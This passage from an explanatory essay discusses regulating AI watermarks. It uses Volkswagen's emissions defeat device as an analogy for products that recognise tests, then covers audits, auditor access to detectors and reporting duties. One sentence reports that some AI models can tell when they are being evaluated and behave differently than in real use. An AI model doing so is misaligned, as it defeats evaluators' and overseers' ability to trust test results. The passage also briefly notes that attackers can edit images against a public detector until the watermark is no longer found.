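The vague duty may still have had some effect. OpenAI held back a text watermark for years, then deployed one in 2026 that works only in the EU or for people who opt in.

Nemecek and colleagues think standards bodies could agree on provisional benchmarks within a year, since researchers have already built suitable tests. They think enforcement for high-risk uses would take two to four years. This timeline may be optimistic, because the first European standard for high-risk AI took more than three years.

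### When the car recognizes the test

A test with a clear number can still give the wrong answer. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory test. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens.

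In the laboratory, the Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, against a limit of about 0.043. Repeated runs gave similar results. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The worse car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The third car mostly stayed within the limit except on hilly roads, so the excess was not inherent to diesel engines.

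The cause was the software that ran Volkswagen's pollution controls fully only during the official test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving and the company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The university's award for the project was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

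The problem was wider than one company. ICCT (2017), the research group that commissioned the road tests, reported that diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles in 11 major markets emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real use. That average presumably includes Volkswagen's cars, but a manufacturer can also tune an engine to do well on a known test without software that detects the test.

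Some AI models can also tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently than in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. Nemecek and colleagues cite the case as a reason not to rely on one fixed test. They want independent auditors to check watermarks before release, at regular intervals afterwards and after any serious failure.

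Access is harder to arrange than it was for cars. If a company makes its watermark detector public, an attacker can keep editing a picture until the detector stops finding the mark, but outsiders can't check the company's claims if the detector stays private. Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving accredited auditors a limited number of tries at using the detector on the company's own premises. The United States already does something similar for encryption products, which private laboratories test under confidentiality before a government agency validates the result.

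### What imperfect tests can support

People who want binding rules for AI now, rather than later, reply that a law can make good use of a test that isn't reliable enough for a pass mark. A duty to report test results requires only that a company run a named test and publish the score. An audit duty requires the company to let in an outside auditor, who can change the test whenever it stops being informative. A duty to report incidents requires legislators to define a serious incident, but it doesn't require a test in advance.

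These duties are also easier to enforce. The EU's Code requires companies to test their marks, report the results, correct proven faults and give authorities access to their detectors on a reasoned request. A company that publishes nothing or refuses access has plainly broken its commitment, even if nobody can say whether its detector is good enough. An uncertain result can still be useful. In 2025, developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a danger.

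Each of these duties has a weakness. A company that picks its own benchmark will probably pick a flattering one, so reports are much more useful if every company has to use the same test. Incident reports come after the harm, which is acceptable for a faulty label but not for an engineered epidemic. Partial measures can also mislead the public. Nemecek and colleagues cite research that found warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the others, and they want companies to disclose the known ways their watermarks fail.

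If every developer published results on the same test for a few years, a regulator could see what the better developers achieve and how much scores vary by chance, and could eventually use this to set the missing pass mark. Until there is a pass mark, an auditor who finds a bad result may have no violation to report. The road tests led to penalties for Volkswagen because American law already limited emissions and banned devices that switch off pollution controls.
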